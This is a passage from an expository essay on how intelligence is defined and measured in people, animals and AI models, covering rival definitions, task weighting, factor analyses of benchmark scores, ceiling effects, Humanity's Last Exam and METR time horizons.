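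Chen defines intelligence as the ability "to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction". He adds the second requirement because two people may predict rain equally well, but only one of them takes an umbrella. Benefiting involves thinking of possible actions and judging how valuable their results would be. If two people foresee a large olive harvest, one may put off buying oil until it gets cheaper, while the other reserves all the oil presses and rents them out at a profit. Chen calls the second person more intelligent.

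Chen also distinguishes quick reactions, such as jumping out of the way of a truck, from spontaneous prediction, in which someone imagines the consequences of various actions without any prompt and revises the forecast as news comes in. Chen concludes that the AI agents now used in business can't be considered intelligent because they lack spontaneous prediction or the ability to benefit.

This verdict is hard to defend. Agents now do much more than react. They carry out long projects, for which they have to plan, check the results and change the plan when something fails. They may have no interests of their own, but Chen allows for benefits to others whom the agent values. Chen's test for a laundry robot also measures benefit by how dry the clothes are, so a robot could do well whether or not it cared about clothes.

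Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, drops benefit, goals and learning altogether. Intelligence here is the ability to take examples of a concept and produce further examples of it. Ng measures how well a system does this by asking whether judges can tell its products from the originals:

Δ = sup<sub>*f* ∈ *F*</sub> |σ({*f*(*x*) : *x* ∈ *S*}) − σ({*f*(*x′*) : *x′* ∈ *Ŝ*})|

*S* is the set of given examples and *Ŝ* is the set of the system's products. Each judge *f*, a person or a program, gives every item a number from 0 to 1, and σ combines the numbers for each set, for instance by averaging them. Δ is the biggest gap any judge finds between the two sets. The system is ε-intelligent for the concept if Δ is no more than a chosen tolerance ε. Suppose an image model imitates the drawings of the Japanese film studio Ghibli, and the critic who finds the biggest gap gives the real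 drawings an average of 0.93 and the imitations 0.89. The gap is 0.04, so the model passes at a tolerance of 0.05 but fails at 0.03.

Ng's formula would give a photocopier a perfect score, because no judge can find a difference between identical sets. Ng accepts that systems which rely on memorisation can qualify as intelligent, and even counts a species producing offspring as an expression of intelligence. But Ng also gives the example of the car, a new member of the concept "conveyance", which already included the horse. Inventing a car is much closer to what people mean by intelligence than copying is, but the formula doesn't give it a higher score.

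Ng also points out that a judge's margin of error must be smaller than the tolerance, which limits how the definition can be applied to very capable systems. For example, judges who are accurate to within 0.05 can't confirm that a system has reached 0.01. The definition doesn't refer to a human standard, but using it still requires judges at least as precise as the performance they are judging.

### Five cases

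The table applies the definitions to the child, the surgeon and three machines. The calculator is an ordinary pocket model. The chess engine beats every human player and doesn't learn from its games. The language model is already released, so it keeps nothing it learns in a conversation unless someone saves it. Some verdicts are the authors' own: Chen's on current AI, the 57 percent for GPT-5, and Ng's on a frozen language model and on a calculus-solving program, which is similar to a calculator. The others follow from the wording of the definitions.

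| Definition | Calculator | Quick-learning child | Surgeon who can't learn | Chess engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the tests test (Boring) | Can't take them | High for the child's age | Possibly high | Can't take them | High score, unclear meaning |
| Profile of human abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Almost nothing | Well below an adult | At most 90% | Almost nothing | 57% for GPT-5 |
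| Goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | Very low | Moderate, rising | High, except where success requires learning | Very low | High, especially with tools |
| Efficiency in learning skills (Chollet) | None | High | None any more | None | Some, within a conversation |
| Adaptation with limited means (Wang) | None | High | Little | Little | Some, within a conversation |
| Prediction | None | Moderate, rising | High in surgery | High in chess | High |
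| Prediction with benefit (Chen) | None | Moderate, rising | High in surgery | None | None |
| Concept fidelity (Ng) | High in arithmetic | Low until taught | High in surgery | High in chess | High in many fields |

The child and the surgeon change places because some definitions measure competence and others measure learning, a distinction Drexler draws. Chollet would rank the child first, and Ng would rank the surgeon first in surgery. Ng suggests keeping both measures under separate names. *Synchronic* capability is the range of things a system can do at one time, and *diachronic* capability is how well it moves on to new ones. A patient who needs an operation tomorrow should ask about synchronic capability, while a medical school choosing students should care more about diachronic capability. For the child and the surgeon, the dispute is mostly about which of two useful measurements to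 call "intelligence".

The calculator and the chess engine do badly under definitions that require breadth. Ng doesn't require it, and treats intelligence as specific to a concept. After 15 to 30 days of training, homing pigeons can classify microscope slides of breast tissue with up to 95 percent accuracy, and Ng considers them intelligent at that task regardless of what else they can do. This definition is precise, but in everyday use, people who call someone intelligent usually expect the person to be good at more than one thing.

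The definitions disagree most about the language model, partly because people disagree about what it can do and partly because it is unclear whether learning that lasts for only one conversation should count. ARC tests learning within a single episode, so it can't show whether a system learns over a longer time. *Continual-ARC* (2026) therefore gives a system a long stream of ARC-style puzzles and lets it train on what it has done. The testers then freeze the system and give it new versions of puzzles from the stream, to measure memorisation, and 100 puzzles of unfamiliar kinds, to measure generalisation. In one experiment, several users worked with the same system over 200 rounds. With more users, the training data became more varied and the system got better at the unfamiliar puzzles.

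A fixed version of a released model resembles the surgeon. If its developers keep retraining it on its own work, the model and the training process together resemble the child. The two systems score differently under Chollet's definition, even though both may have the same product name.

### One intelligence or many

All these definitions, even Ng's, let us say that one system is more intelligent than another, at least at something. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a deeper disagreement about whether such comparisons make sense across very different systems. *Realists* believe intelligence is a single capacity, that science can discover what it consists of, and that we can rank animals, people and machines by how much of it they have. *Pluralists* believe there are many kinds of intelligence,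 each tied to a particular body and environment, with no common scale. The paper classes Legg and Hutter, and Chollet's benchmark, as realist. It also compares this disagreement to the argument over whether *g* is a real capacity or only a useful statistic.

The desert ant is one of the pluralists' main examples. An ant looking for food tracks the distance and direction of each part of its route, a method called path integration. If it has gone 40 metres east and then 30 metres north, the nest is 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west, and the ant can head straight there. This works very well on open ground with no landmarks, but it would be a poor choice in a forest, where trees block the straight line and there are plenty of landmarks. Pluralists conclude that the best method depends on the setting.

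Realists reply that the ant and the forest animal are solving the same problem of finding a good path with incomplete information. They differ only in method, just as two programs can sort a list in different ways. A general theory of intelligence could predict which method suits which terrain.

Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description human observers impose on the ant. According to Oldenburg and colleagues, pluralists would say the ant merely follows chemical gradients that happened to help its ancestors survive. This conflicts with the original example, in which the ant calculates its way home from distances and directions. If the ant does that, then finding the way home is a fair description of its problem, and the realists have the stronger argument here. But they have shown only that the two animals share one problem, not that a single capacity explains how animals solve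 all their problems.

Pluralism has a more serious difficulty. If a kind of intelligence is any cognitive strategy that works in its own environment, every surviving species is intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that the word would then no longer distinguish anything. They suggest that pluralists turn to other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to others, how efficient it is for its environment and how innovative it is compared with other agents. This is reasonable, but it gives up on defining intelligence. It also brings back comparison, because calling one system more dangerous or innovative than another ranks them.

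When larger AI models improve at many tasks at once, realists see a general capacity growing, while pluralists see developers getting better at many separate tests. Some abilities appear to arrive suddenly, and pluralists argue that strict marking can create this impression by making steady progress look like a leap. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit number, and the answer counts only if every digit is correct. If the model gets each digit right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole number right 11 percent of the time. At 90 percent per digit the figure is 35 percent, and at 99 percent it is 90 percent.

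Realists and pluralists also disagree about what a model's failures show. When GPT-4 was bad at long-term planning, realists expected engineers to fix the problem, while pluralists took it as a sign of a basic mismatch between language models and human thought. Models have since become much better at planning, which supports the realists' forecast. It doesn't prove that a single capacity improved, since developers may have improved several.

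Many researchers hold a position in between. Someone can believe that intelligence is one thing and still test each field separately, because nobody yet has a good universal measure. Some rankings also don't depend on whether intelligence is one thing or many. If one system does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, even a pluralist can agree that it is more capable. The dispute matters when each system does better in some environments, as the ant does in the desert and the forest animal among the trees, because ranking them requires deciding how much weight to give each environment.

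## How the choice and weighting of tasks decide the score

Three hypothetical systems take the same three tasks, each scored out of 100. System A is excellent at the first task and poor at the others, B performs more evenly across the tasks, and C does well on all three.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 72 |
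| B | 50 | 80 | 60 | 63.3 | 58 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 70 | 83.3 | 88 |

B beats A if the three tasks count equally, but A leads by 14 points if the first task makes up 60 percent of the total. If tasks 2 and 3 split the remaining weight equally, A takes the lead once the first task counts for more than about 38 percent, so raising the first task's weight from a third to two fifths would reverse the ranking.

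Testers can also give tasks unequal influence without meaning to. Suppose all systems score between 88 and 92 on one task and between 20 and 80 on another. Even with equal weights, the second task will almost entirely determine the ranking. WAIS-5's scaled scores avoid this, but they depend on how much people in the reference group differ.

C scores higher than A and B on every task, so it has the highest average under any positive weighting. Mathematicians say that C *dominates* A and B. But C's lead is guaranteed only for this set of tasks. Suppose the tester adds a fourth task, on which C scores 10 and A scores 60. With equal weights, C still leads by 65 to 60, but if the new task counts for half the total, A leads by 60 to 47.

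One system is also less likely to dominate another in a longer test. If two systems were equally good and chance decided each task, one of them would win every task in a quarter of three-task tests, but in only about one in 500 ten-task tests.

### No free lunch

A tester can't avoid choosing tasks by using every possible task and weighting them all equally. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that all programs that search for the best of many options do equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a certain kind. This is known as a "no free lunch" theorem. Wolpert had published a similar result for learning and prediction in 1996, which is easier to illustrate.

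Suppose a lamp is either on or off each day. You watch it for two days and then predict the third. There are eight possible histories, and the table shows how two simple rules do in each.

| First two days | Third day | "Same as yesterday" | "Opposite of yesterday" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On, on | On | Right | Wrong |
| On, on | Off | Wrong | Right |
| On, off | On | Wrong | Right |
| On, off | Off | Right | Wrong |
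| Off, on | On | Right | Wrong |
| Off, on | Off | Wrong | Right |
| Off, off | On | Wrong | Right |
| Off, off | Off | Right | Wrong |

Each rule is right four times out of eight, and a cleverer rule would do no better. A rule makes one prediction for each of the four possible beginnings, and each beginning has two possible continuations, only one of which matches the prediction. Watching for longer doesn't help. After a thousand days with the lamp on, there is still one history in which it stays on the next day and one in which it goes off.

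Since all rules have the same total, a rule that beats another in one history must lose to it in some other history. So no rule can dominate another over the complete set of histories the way C dominates A and B on three tasks.

Systems can still differ in intelligence despite the theorem, because weighting every history equally assumes that the past tells us nothing about the future, which isn't true in our world. If lamps stay as they were on 90 percent of days, a system that predicts "same as yesterday" will be right 90 percent of the time, and one that predicts the opposite will be right only 10 percent of the time. The theorem means that a measure of intelligence has to give some possible worlds more weight than others. Legg and Hutter, for example, give more weight to simpler ones.

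### Tests that don't suit the test-taker

In practice, testers choose only a few of all the possible tasks, and research on animals shows how a choice that looks reasonable can mislead them. Elephants have large brains, cooperate and can recognise themselves in mirrors, yet they used to do badly in tests of insight, which require an animal to solve a problem suddenly, without trial and error. In the classic experiments, by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler, chimpanzees used sticks and boxes to get bananas that hung out of reach.

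In *Insightful Problem Solving in an Asian Elephant*, Foerder, Galloway and colleagues (2011) tested three elephants at the National Zoo in Washington. They first put fruit on the far side of the bars of the indoor enclosure and gave the elephants bamboo sticks. None of the elephants tried to reach the fruit with a stick, although they used the sticks to scratch themselves, hit things and pry at doors. The researchers then hung fruit from a cable outdoors and provided sticks and an object to stand on.

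In his seventh session outdoors, a seven-year-old male elephant called Kandula rolled a large plastic cube under the fruit, put his front feet on it and reached the food. Nobody had seen him move an object for this purpose before. In the next day's session he used the cube nine times to reach food and other things, including blossoms on an overhanging tree. When the researchers hid the cube, he found it and brought it back. When they took it away, he stood on a tractor tyre and later on a large ball.

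Foerder and colleagues think elephants failed in earlier studies because they had to use sticks to reach food. A chimpanzee holding a stick can still look for food and smell it, but an elephant has to hold the stick with its trunk, which is also its nose and its most sensitive organ of touch. Gripping the stick curls the tip of the trunk backwards and may close it, so the elephant loses track of the food.

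The experiment didn't test this explanation separately, and only one of the three elephants, Kandula, solved the problem. The two females had a tub to stand on, but used neither the tub nor the sticks to get food in 28 sessions. The younger female, Kandula's mother, had several times moved objects and stood on them to reach things as an adolescent, so her failure in the experiment is poor evidence that she couldn't do it. Kandula's success doesn't show how many elephants have this ability, but it is a good reason to doubt that the earlier failures were due to a lack of it.

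In *What is intelligent life?*, the archaeologists Desmond and Haslam compare two ways California ground squirrels avoid predators. The squirrels chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur, which disguises their scent from snakes. They also freeze, which works against their natural predators, but they do it in front of cars too. Using the snake skin looks clever, and freezing in front of a car looks stupid. Desmond and Haslam conclude that intelligence is a label people apply when a solution surprises them. That goes too far, since the elephant Kandula got the fruit whether or not it surprised anybody. But they are right that an observer who saw only one of these habits would get a misleading impression of the squirrel.

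The form of a question can also make a large difference to how well language models score. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted three psychological tests for ten models. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes known to be empty. In one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 when it got only pictures of the boxes and 0.99 when it also got text, even though the text added no information about the game. The 11 people who played the game did not do significantly better with either pictures or text.

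Another of the tests used 200 puzzles in which the model had to complete a pattern of letters and symbols. With eight answers to choose from, Claude Sonnet 4 got 56 percent right and GPT-5 got 54 percent. When the models had to write the answers themselves, Claude fell to 38.5 percent and GPT-5 rose to 60.5 percent. The researchers had turned off Claude's step-by-step reasoning in this test because it kept running out of space, which may have affected the comparison. Still, the result on the same puzzles could be either a near tie or a 22-point lead for GPT-5, depending on the answer format.

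### The Seagull Test

The best-known test of machine intelligence requires a machine to behave like a person. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a human and a machine. The machine passes if the interrogator can't tell which is which. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) uses a parable to argue against this choice of task.

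In one thought experiment, the only flying animals known on a large Nordic island are seagulls. Two philosophers there try to define flight. They can't define it as moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, or as having wings and feathers, because penguins have both. So they devise a Seagull Test. One radar screen tracks a real gull and another tracks a machine, and the machine passes if the philosophers can never tell the two apart. Helicopters, jet aircraft, bats and hummingbirds all fail, because the philosophers have invented "a test for flight as practiced by a Nordic seagull".

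French accepted that anything able to pass the Turing test would be intelligent. But he objected that failing it doesn't prove a lack of intelligence, so the test can't detect intelligence that differs from ours. It also can't measure degrees of intelligence, such as the difference between a sparrow and a dog.

To show how much the Turing test depends on being human, French proposed questions about associations that people pick up over their lives. For example, an interrogator could ask for ratings of "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, dry leaves as hiding places, or banana splits as medicine. The interrogator could put the same questions to a group of people beforehand and then see which candidate's answers were closer to theirs. French believed that only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

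That prediction has not held up. Language models have learned many human associations from what people have written, without having the experiences behind them. His criticism of the test still holds, because a machine that learns to rate cereal names as people do has become more like a person but not necessarily more intelligent. To pass the test, a machine that multiplies far better than people can would have to hide that ability.

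### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that making the task set larger and fairer cannot produce a single scale for all intelligent systems. They imagine someone who sorts all thinking into types of task, gives each type a weight and combines the scores into one number, perhaps with a rule that failing badly at an important task lowers the total. A system might score 3.56 under this scheme. But someone else could design an equally sensible scheme that gives a very different result, and there would be no way to say which was correct.

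The tester also chooses how to combine the scores. A tester who thinks a system is only as good as its weakest ability might use its lowest score as the total instead of an average. B then beats A by 50 to 40, whatever weights the average would have used.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest asking how similar a system is to us instead of how high it is on the scale. They call intelligence *familiar* to the degree that it works like ours. A dog's is more familiar than an octopus's. AI has *strange intelligence*, which combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns we aren't used to, sometimes within a single subject.

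One of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's examples is image-recognition programs, which can mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to notice. Some programs have made errors as absurd as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. In experiments they cite, the programs were responding consistently to features of the images that people can't see, though critics had taken the errors as proof that the programs understood nothing. People also make systematic mistakes with optical illusions, and nobody thinks this shows that humans lack general intelligence. The two philosophers conclude that one ridiculous error doesn't prove that a system has little general ability, and that one excellent result, on an IQ test for instance, doesn't prove that it has a lot.

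This is good advice, but the argument against a single scale is weaker than it looks. Health has no uniquely correct formula either, and doctors could disagree about whether a bad back is worse than mild asthma. Yet an Olympic rower is healthier than someone in intensive care. Similarly, reasonable weightings of tasks may rank A and B differently and still all put C first.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to remain better than AI at some things, which would make superintelligence in Bostrom's sense unlikely. This expectation doesn't follow from the lack of a scale, because an AI system could beat people at every task they care about, and we could see that without weighting the tasks.

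Their argument depends on how strongly different abilities correlate. They say that a single scale loses a lot of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. They describe people's intellectual skills as poorly correlated, but *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) gives the average correlation between mental tests as about 0.45 to 0.50. The correlations are often higher for AI models.

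### Do AI scores rise together?

Strong correlations make the weighting less important. Suppose one tester gives the first of three tasks 80 percent of the weight and the others 10 percent each, while another tester gives the 80 percent to the third task. If the scores vary equally on each task and every pair of tasks has a correlation of *r*, the two testers' totals have a correlation of

(*r* + 0.17(1 − *r*)) / (*r* + 0.66(1 − *r*))

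If the tasks are unrelated, the correlation between the two testers' scores is 0.26, so they will often disagree about which systems are better. If the average correlation between tasks, *r*, is 0.45, as it is for people, the correlation between their scores rises to 0.67. Ilić and Gignac found an average *r* of 0.73 for language models, which gives 0.85. At that level, two testers with nearly opposite priorities would produce fairly similar rankings.

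Several researchers have applied factor analysis, or the similar method of principal components, to AI models' scores. Both methods show how much of the variance (the differences among the models' scores) each underlying dimension accounts for. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, studied early models on tasks such as summarising news and solving puzzles. Ilić and Gignac used tests of knowledge, reading and mathematics. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used five well-known benchmarks in general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, and Haznitrama and colleagues used ten benchmarks reported by Artificial Analysis. *CogBattery* (2026) instead gave models tasks like those psychologists give people.

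| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by one general factor |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% by one factor |
| *CogBattery* | 54 | Psychological tasks | 39% by the first of two components |

In people, a general factor usually explains 40 to 50 percent of the variance in cognitive test scores. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research group Epoch AI, applies a similar analysis to the scores behind the group's index of AI capabilities, which draws on 39 benchmarks. The first component accounts for about half the variance.

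These percentages aren't directly comparable. With five unrelated tests, the first component would account for at least 20 percent of the variance, while with 39 it could account for less than 3 percent. Explaining half the variance in a few dozen varied benchmarks may therefore be as impressive as explaining 90 percent in five.

The choice of tests also affects the result. Ilić and Gignac included no tests of spatial ability, which they acknowledge may have inflated their general factor. They also removed some questions that didn't correlate positively with the rest of their test. The 2023 study's three factors (reasoning, comprehension and predicting the next word) were only moderately correlated. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicting results partly to test collections too narrow to reveal how models' abilities are organised.

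Some tests fit the general pattern badly. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) compared models' results on two editions of Chollet's ARC puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. They also looked at practical tasks, such as answering questions and extracting information from text. Models that did better on the puzzles didn't reliably do better on the rest. LMArena votes partly reflect what people like to read, so the mismatch isn't necessarily a fault of the puzzles.

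Haznitrama and colleagues found a similar separation. Scores on their picture puzzles correlated at 0.87 with scores on the second edition of ARC, but at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. The 0.87 figure comes from just six models, so it is very uncertain. If the pattern is real, adding abstract picture puzzles to an index could change the ranking of models much more than adding another science exam.

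Dhar and colleagues conclude that testers should measure generality instead of intelligence, and they define generality as a model's expected performance across a whole environment of tasks. But calculating expected performance requires assigning each task a probability, and those probabilities weight the tasks in the score.

One recommendation is to measure how quickly success falls as tasks get harder. This separates a system that solves all the easy problems and none of the hard ones from one that solves the same number but fails unpredictably. Ranking tasks by difficulty is a problem, though, because the ranking depends on who or what is doing them. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a calculator, while tying a shoelace is easy for most people and impossible for a calculator.

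### Why the scores go together

Even a strong general factor in AI scores needn't come from a single ability. Krakauer points out that language models, unlike the people in a psychological study, learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that companies try to make them do well on popular benchmarks. Models are also released one after another, and later ones do better than earlier ones on all kinds of tasks, which produces correlations even between unrelated skills.

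To estimate the effect of time, Krakauer predicted each model's score on each benchmark from its release date, then analysed only the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent. Release dates therefore explain some of the pattern but far from all of it, at least for these 19 models.

Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that different benchmarks produce, and the correlation is nearly as high between subjects (0.68) as within one (0.79). It warns that a wide range of release dates can raise these figures, because a model from 2019 and one from 2025 will come out in the same order on almost any test. A buyer choosing between two models released in the same month should expect less agreement, and the choice of weights may well decide which one scores higher.

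Model size has a similar effect, since larger models are usually better at many things at once. Among the models in *CogBattery*, the first component correlated at about 0.8 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training.

Epoch AI distinguishes two possible explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world there is one underlying ability, and a developer who improves it makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. For example, skill at chemistry might depend only on what a company spends on chemistry, and skill at law only on what it spends on law. If every company divides its budget equally between the two, the richest will have the best model in both. The scores will correlate perfectly, although getting better at one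 does nothing for the other.

Benchmark scores can look almost the same whether they rise together because of a deep general ability or because developers happen to train for many skills at once. Epoch AI found a hint of the second explanation in the second component of its analysis, which was much weaker than the first and separated Anthropic's Claude models from OpenAI's. The Claude models of 2024 and 2025 were relatively good at computer-use tasks and relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics, which roughly matched what Anthropic was known to be working on. The component was only borderline statistically significant. A better test would be a benchmark unlike anything developers had trained for. If scores on it rose with the others, that would favour a deep ability, but outsiders rarely know what a model saw in training.

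Which explanation is right may not matter to someone who only wants to rank today's models, but it matters a great deal for predicting how a model will do on a task that isn't in any benchmark. In a deep world, a high index score is a good reason to expect success on such a task. In a contingent world, the model may fail because nobody paid to train it in that skill.

Correlations found in one group may also not hold in another, which is why Boring wanted them checked separately for animals. In *CogBattery*, working-memory tasks had an average correlation of 0.32 among people but only 0.08 among models. When *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* put humans on the same scale as AI models, a single dimension no longer worked well, because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. Correlations among AI models therefore help rank models against each other, but help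 much less in ranking them against people.

### An intelligence explosion without a single scale

The lack of a common scale might seem to undermine Good's prediction of an "intelligence explosion", in which an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines, which would design better ones in turn. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence needs a single quantity on its vertical axis.

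The philosopher David Chalmers answered this kind of objection in his 2010 paper *The Singularity*. His argument starts with one ability that can be used to increase itself, such as skill at designing AI systems. If we can build a system with more of this ability than we have, and if each increase lets the system build a successor with a comparable further increase, the ability will keep growing unless something stops it. The argument also requires that a second ability we care about, such as scientific discovery, rise with the first. It does not require adding the two together or deciding how much each contributes to intelligence.

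His argument doesn't need weights for all possible tasks, but anyone checking whether an explosion was under way would still have to measure skill at designing AI. That skill includes having ideas, writing code and choosing experiments, and a system might improve at some of these faster than at others. The second step also relies on a correlation between abilities. If abilities are deeply connected, a machine that gets much better at designing AI should get better at science too. If they are separate, its successors will need data and experiments to get better at science, and a laboratory experiment may take months however clever the system that designed it.

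## Human performance as the scale, and what happens at its top

A score of 85 out of 100 means little by itself, so testers usually compare it with people's scores. Suppose adults picked at random average 30 on a biology test, biologists average 80, and a team of biologists with a library and a week to work reaches 97. Whether a machine that scores 85 is above or below human level then depends on which people it is compared with, what they could consult and how long they had.

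### Which people, with which tools

Genewein and colleagues settle these questions by choosing today's median person as the standard for AGI, and tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years and the technology of 2010 as the standard for superintelligence. The two standards are very far apart, since 20,000 experts would put 200,000 years of work into a single task in ten years. A system as good as an expert in every field, but no better, would fall in between. Genewein and colleagues think it would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, and it would be unlike any person, since nobody is an expert in everything.

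They admit that a human standard changes over time. People become more capable as their tools, textbooks and schools improve, so a machine could be above human level one year and below it ten years later without having changed. Fixing the technology at 2010 keeps the standard constant but makes the comparison hypothetical, because nobody can assemble the experts, take away everything invented since and wait a decade. Historical records can sometimes substitute for the experiment. Mathematicians have spent decades on the Navier–Stokes problem without solving it, which is some reason to think that the hypothetical group would have failed too. Few fields outside mathematics keep such clear records of what people have tried and failed to do.

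Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition that needs no date, under which a system would be superintelligent if it did virtually as well alone as with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence" and reject it for two reasons. It is a stricter standard, perhaps much stricter, because people may keep improving a very capable AI's results for a long time. Readers might also conclude from it that such a system would make people obsolete, although people would still have to direct it towards results they found worthwhile.

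Neither reason shows that the definition is wrong, and it has the advantage that testers could run the comparison. Its weakness is that a system can pass because its partners are uncritical. If the people in the group accept whatever the machine proposes, the group will score the same as the machine alone, even if more critical partners would have caught some of its mistakes.

### Why a test stops measuring near its top

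Comparing a machine with people also requires a test that can register the difference. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that psychologists developed for exams, shows when a test fails to do so. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, from the record of who got what right. In its simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between the two:

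chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(ability − difficulty)</sup>)

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The table shows what happens on a test of 100 questions, all of difficulty 2. In the third column, five of the questions have a wrong answer key, so correct answers to them earn nothing. The last column gives the approximate standard error, which is the typical distance between a test-taker's real ability and the ability estimated from a test without faults.

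| Ability | Expected score | Expected score with five wrong keys | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 47.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 95.3 | 90.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 99.75 | 94.8 | 2.0 |
| 11 | 99.99 | 95.0 | 9.0 |

Each row is three units of ability above the last. The first two steps add about 45 points each, but the third adds only 4.5 and the fourth a quarter of a point, which is the ceiling effect. At ability 8, the system makes one mistake for every four times it takes the whole test, and the standard error is ten times as large as at ability 2.

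Wrong keys do the most harm at the top, where systems make few real mistakes. A system of ability 5 makes 4.7 mistakes on average and one of ability 8 makes 0.25. With five wrong keys, the better system scores 94.8, about what the weaker one would score on a test with no wrong keys, so someone who doesn't know how many keys are wrong can't tell from the score which system took the test. If both take the same faulty test, the better one should still lead by about four points. But if the weaker system makes the same five mistakes as the people who wrote the key, it gets credit for them and moves ahead with 95.5. This can easily happen when a mistake is common in textbooks that both the experts and the model learned from.

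Harder questions would solve the problem, since a hundred questions of difficulty 8 would measure a system of ability 8 as precisely as the present ones measure a system of ability 2. But somebody has to write them and know the answers. According to Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks*, benchmarks used to have four features: text-only questions, easy grading, short tasks and human experts who did better than AI. Its example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that stayed useful for an unusually long time. Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the Diamond version of GPQA from its index in September 2026 because models had saturated it. Epoch AI recommends giving up one of the four features, for instance by adding pictures or longer tasks, and accepting that such tests take more time and money to make.

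Testers can also distinguish somewhat better between high-scoring models by scoring more strictly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 problems that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four similar problems. The best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Much of this drop is simple arithmetic, because a model that is right 97 percent of the time will get four independent problems all right only 89 percent of the time. The stricter rule spreads out scores near the top, turning 97 and 99 percent into 89 and 96, but it makes practically no difference for a model that is right 99.99 percent of the time.

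### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam was an attempt to write questions that would stay hard for AI models as they improved. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to its 2,500 questions, which include translating a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone and counting the tendons supported by a particular hummingbird bone. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026) describes how the organisers tried every question on leading AI models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. When the exam came out in early 2025, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.1 percent and OpenAI's o1 scored 8 percent.

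Those first scores mostly reflect how the organisers made the exam. A model used to filter the questions will start near zero however much it knows, because the organisers removed the questions it could answer. An equally able model that wasn't used in the filtering would score higher, because it would fail on somewhat different questions. Some of the early rise in scores may therefore not reflect greater ability.

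By January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with 38.3 percent, ahead of GPT-5 with 25.3 percent. If all the questions were equally difficult, the rise from 8 to 38.3 percent would be an improvement of about two units on the table's scale. The same improvement would add only four percentage points to the score of a model that started at 95.3 percent. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis was ranking models on a benchmark called HLE-Diamond. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Claude Fable 5.2 first on that benchmark and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

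Human level is hard to define on this exam. Each contributor could presumably answer a few questions in one specialty, but hardly anyone both reads Palmyrene and knows the bones of hummingbirds. A model that scores 38 percent therefore almost certainly does better than any individual would, but worse than the contributors would as a group. The exam's creators write that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself suggest that a system could do research on its own.

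The filter also tends to raise the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts send in 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and the models know the right answer to 80 percent. Of the 950 sound questions, the filter removes the 760 that the models answer correctly and leaves 190. It removes hardly any of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly doesn't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 percent to 21 percent. A perfect model would then score 79 percent, and a model could score higher only by giving some of the key's wrong answers. Reviewers can find some of the faulty questions afterwards, but only if they know the subject better than the person who wrote the question.

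### Hours of human work as a unit

The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task takes people rather than what share of questions they get right. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model may need much less time than a person. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program checks the results.

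To calculate a horizon, METR first pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts the tasks, usually six times each. Finally METR fits a curve to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log<sub>2</sub> *t*

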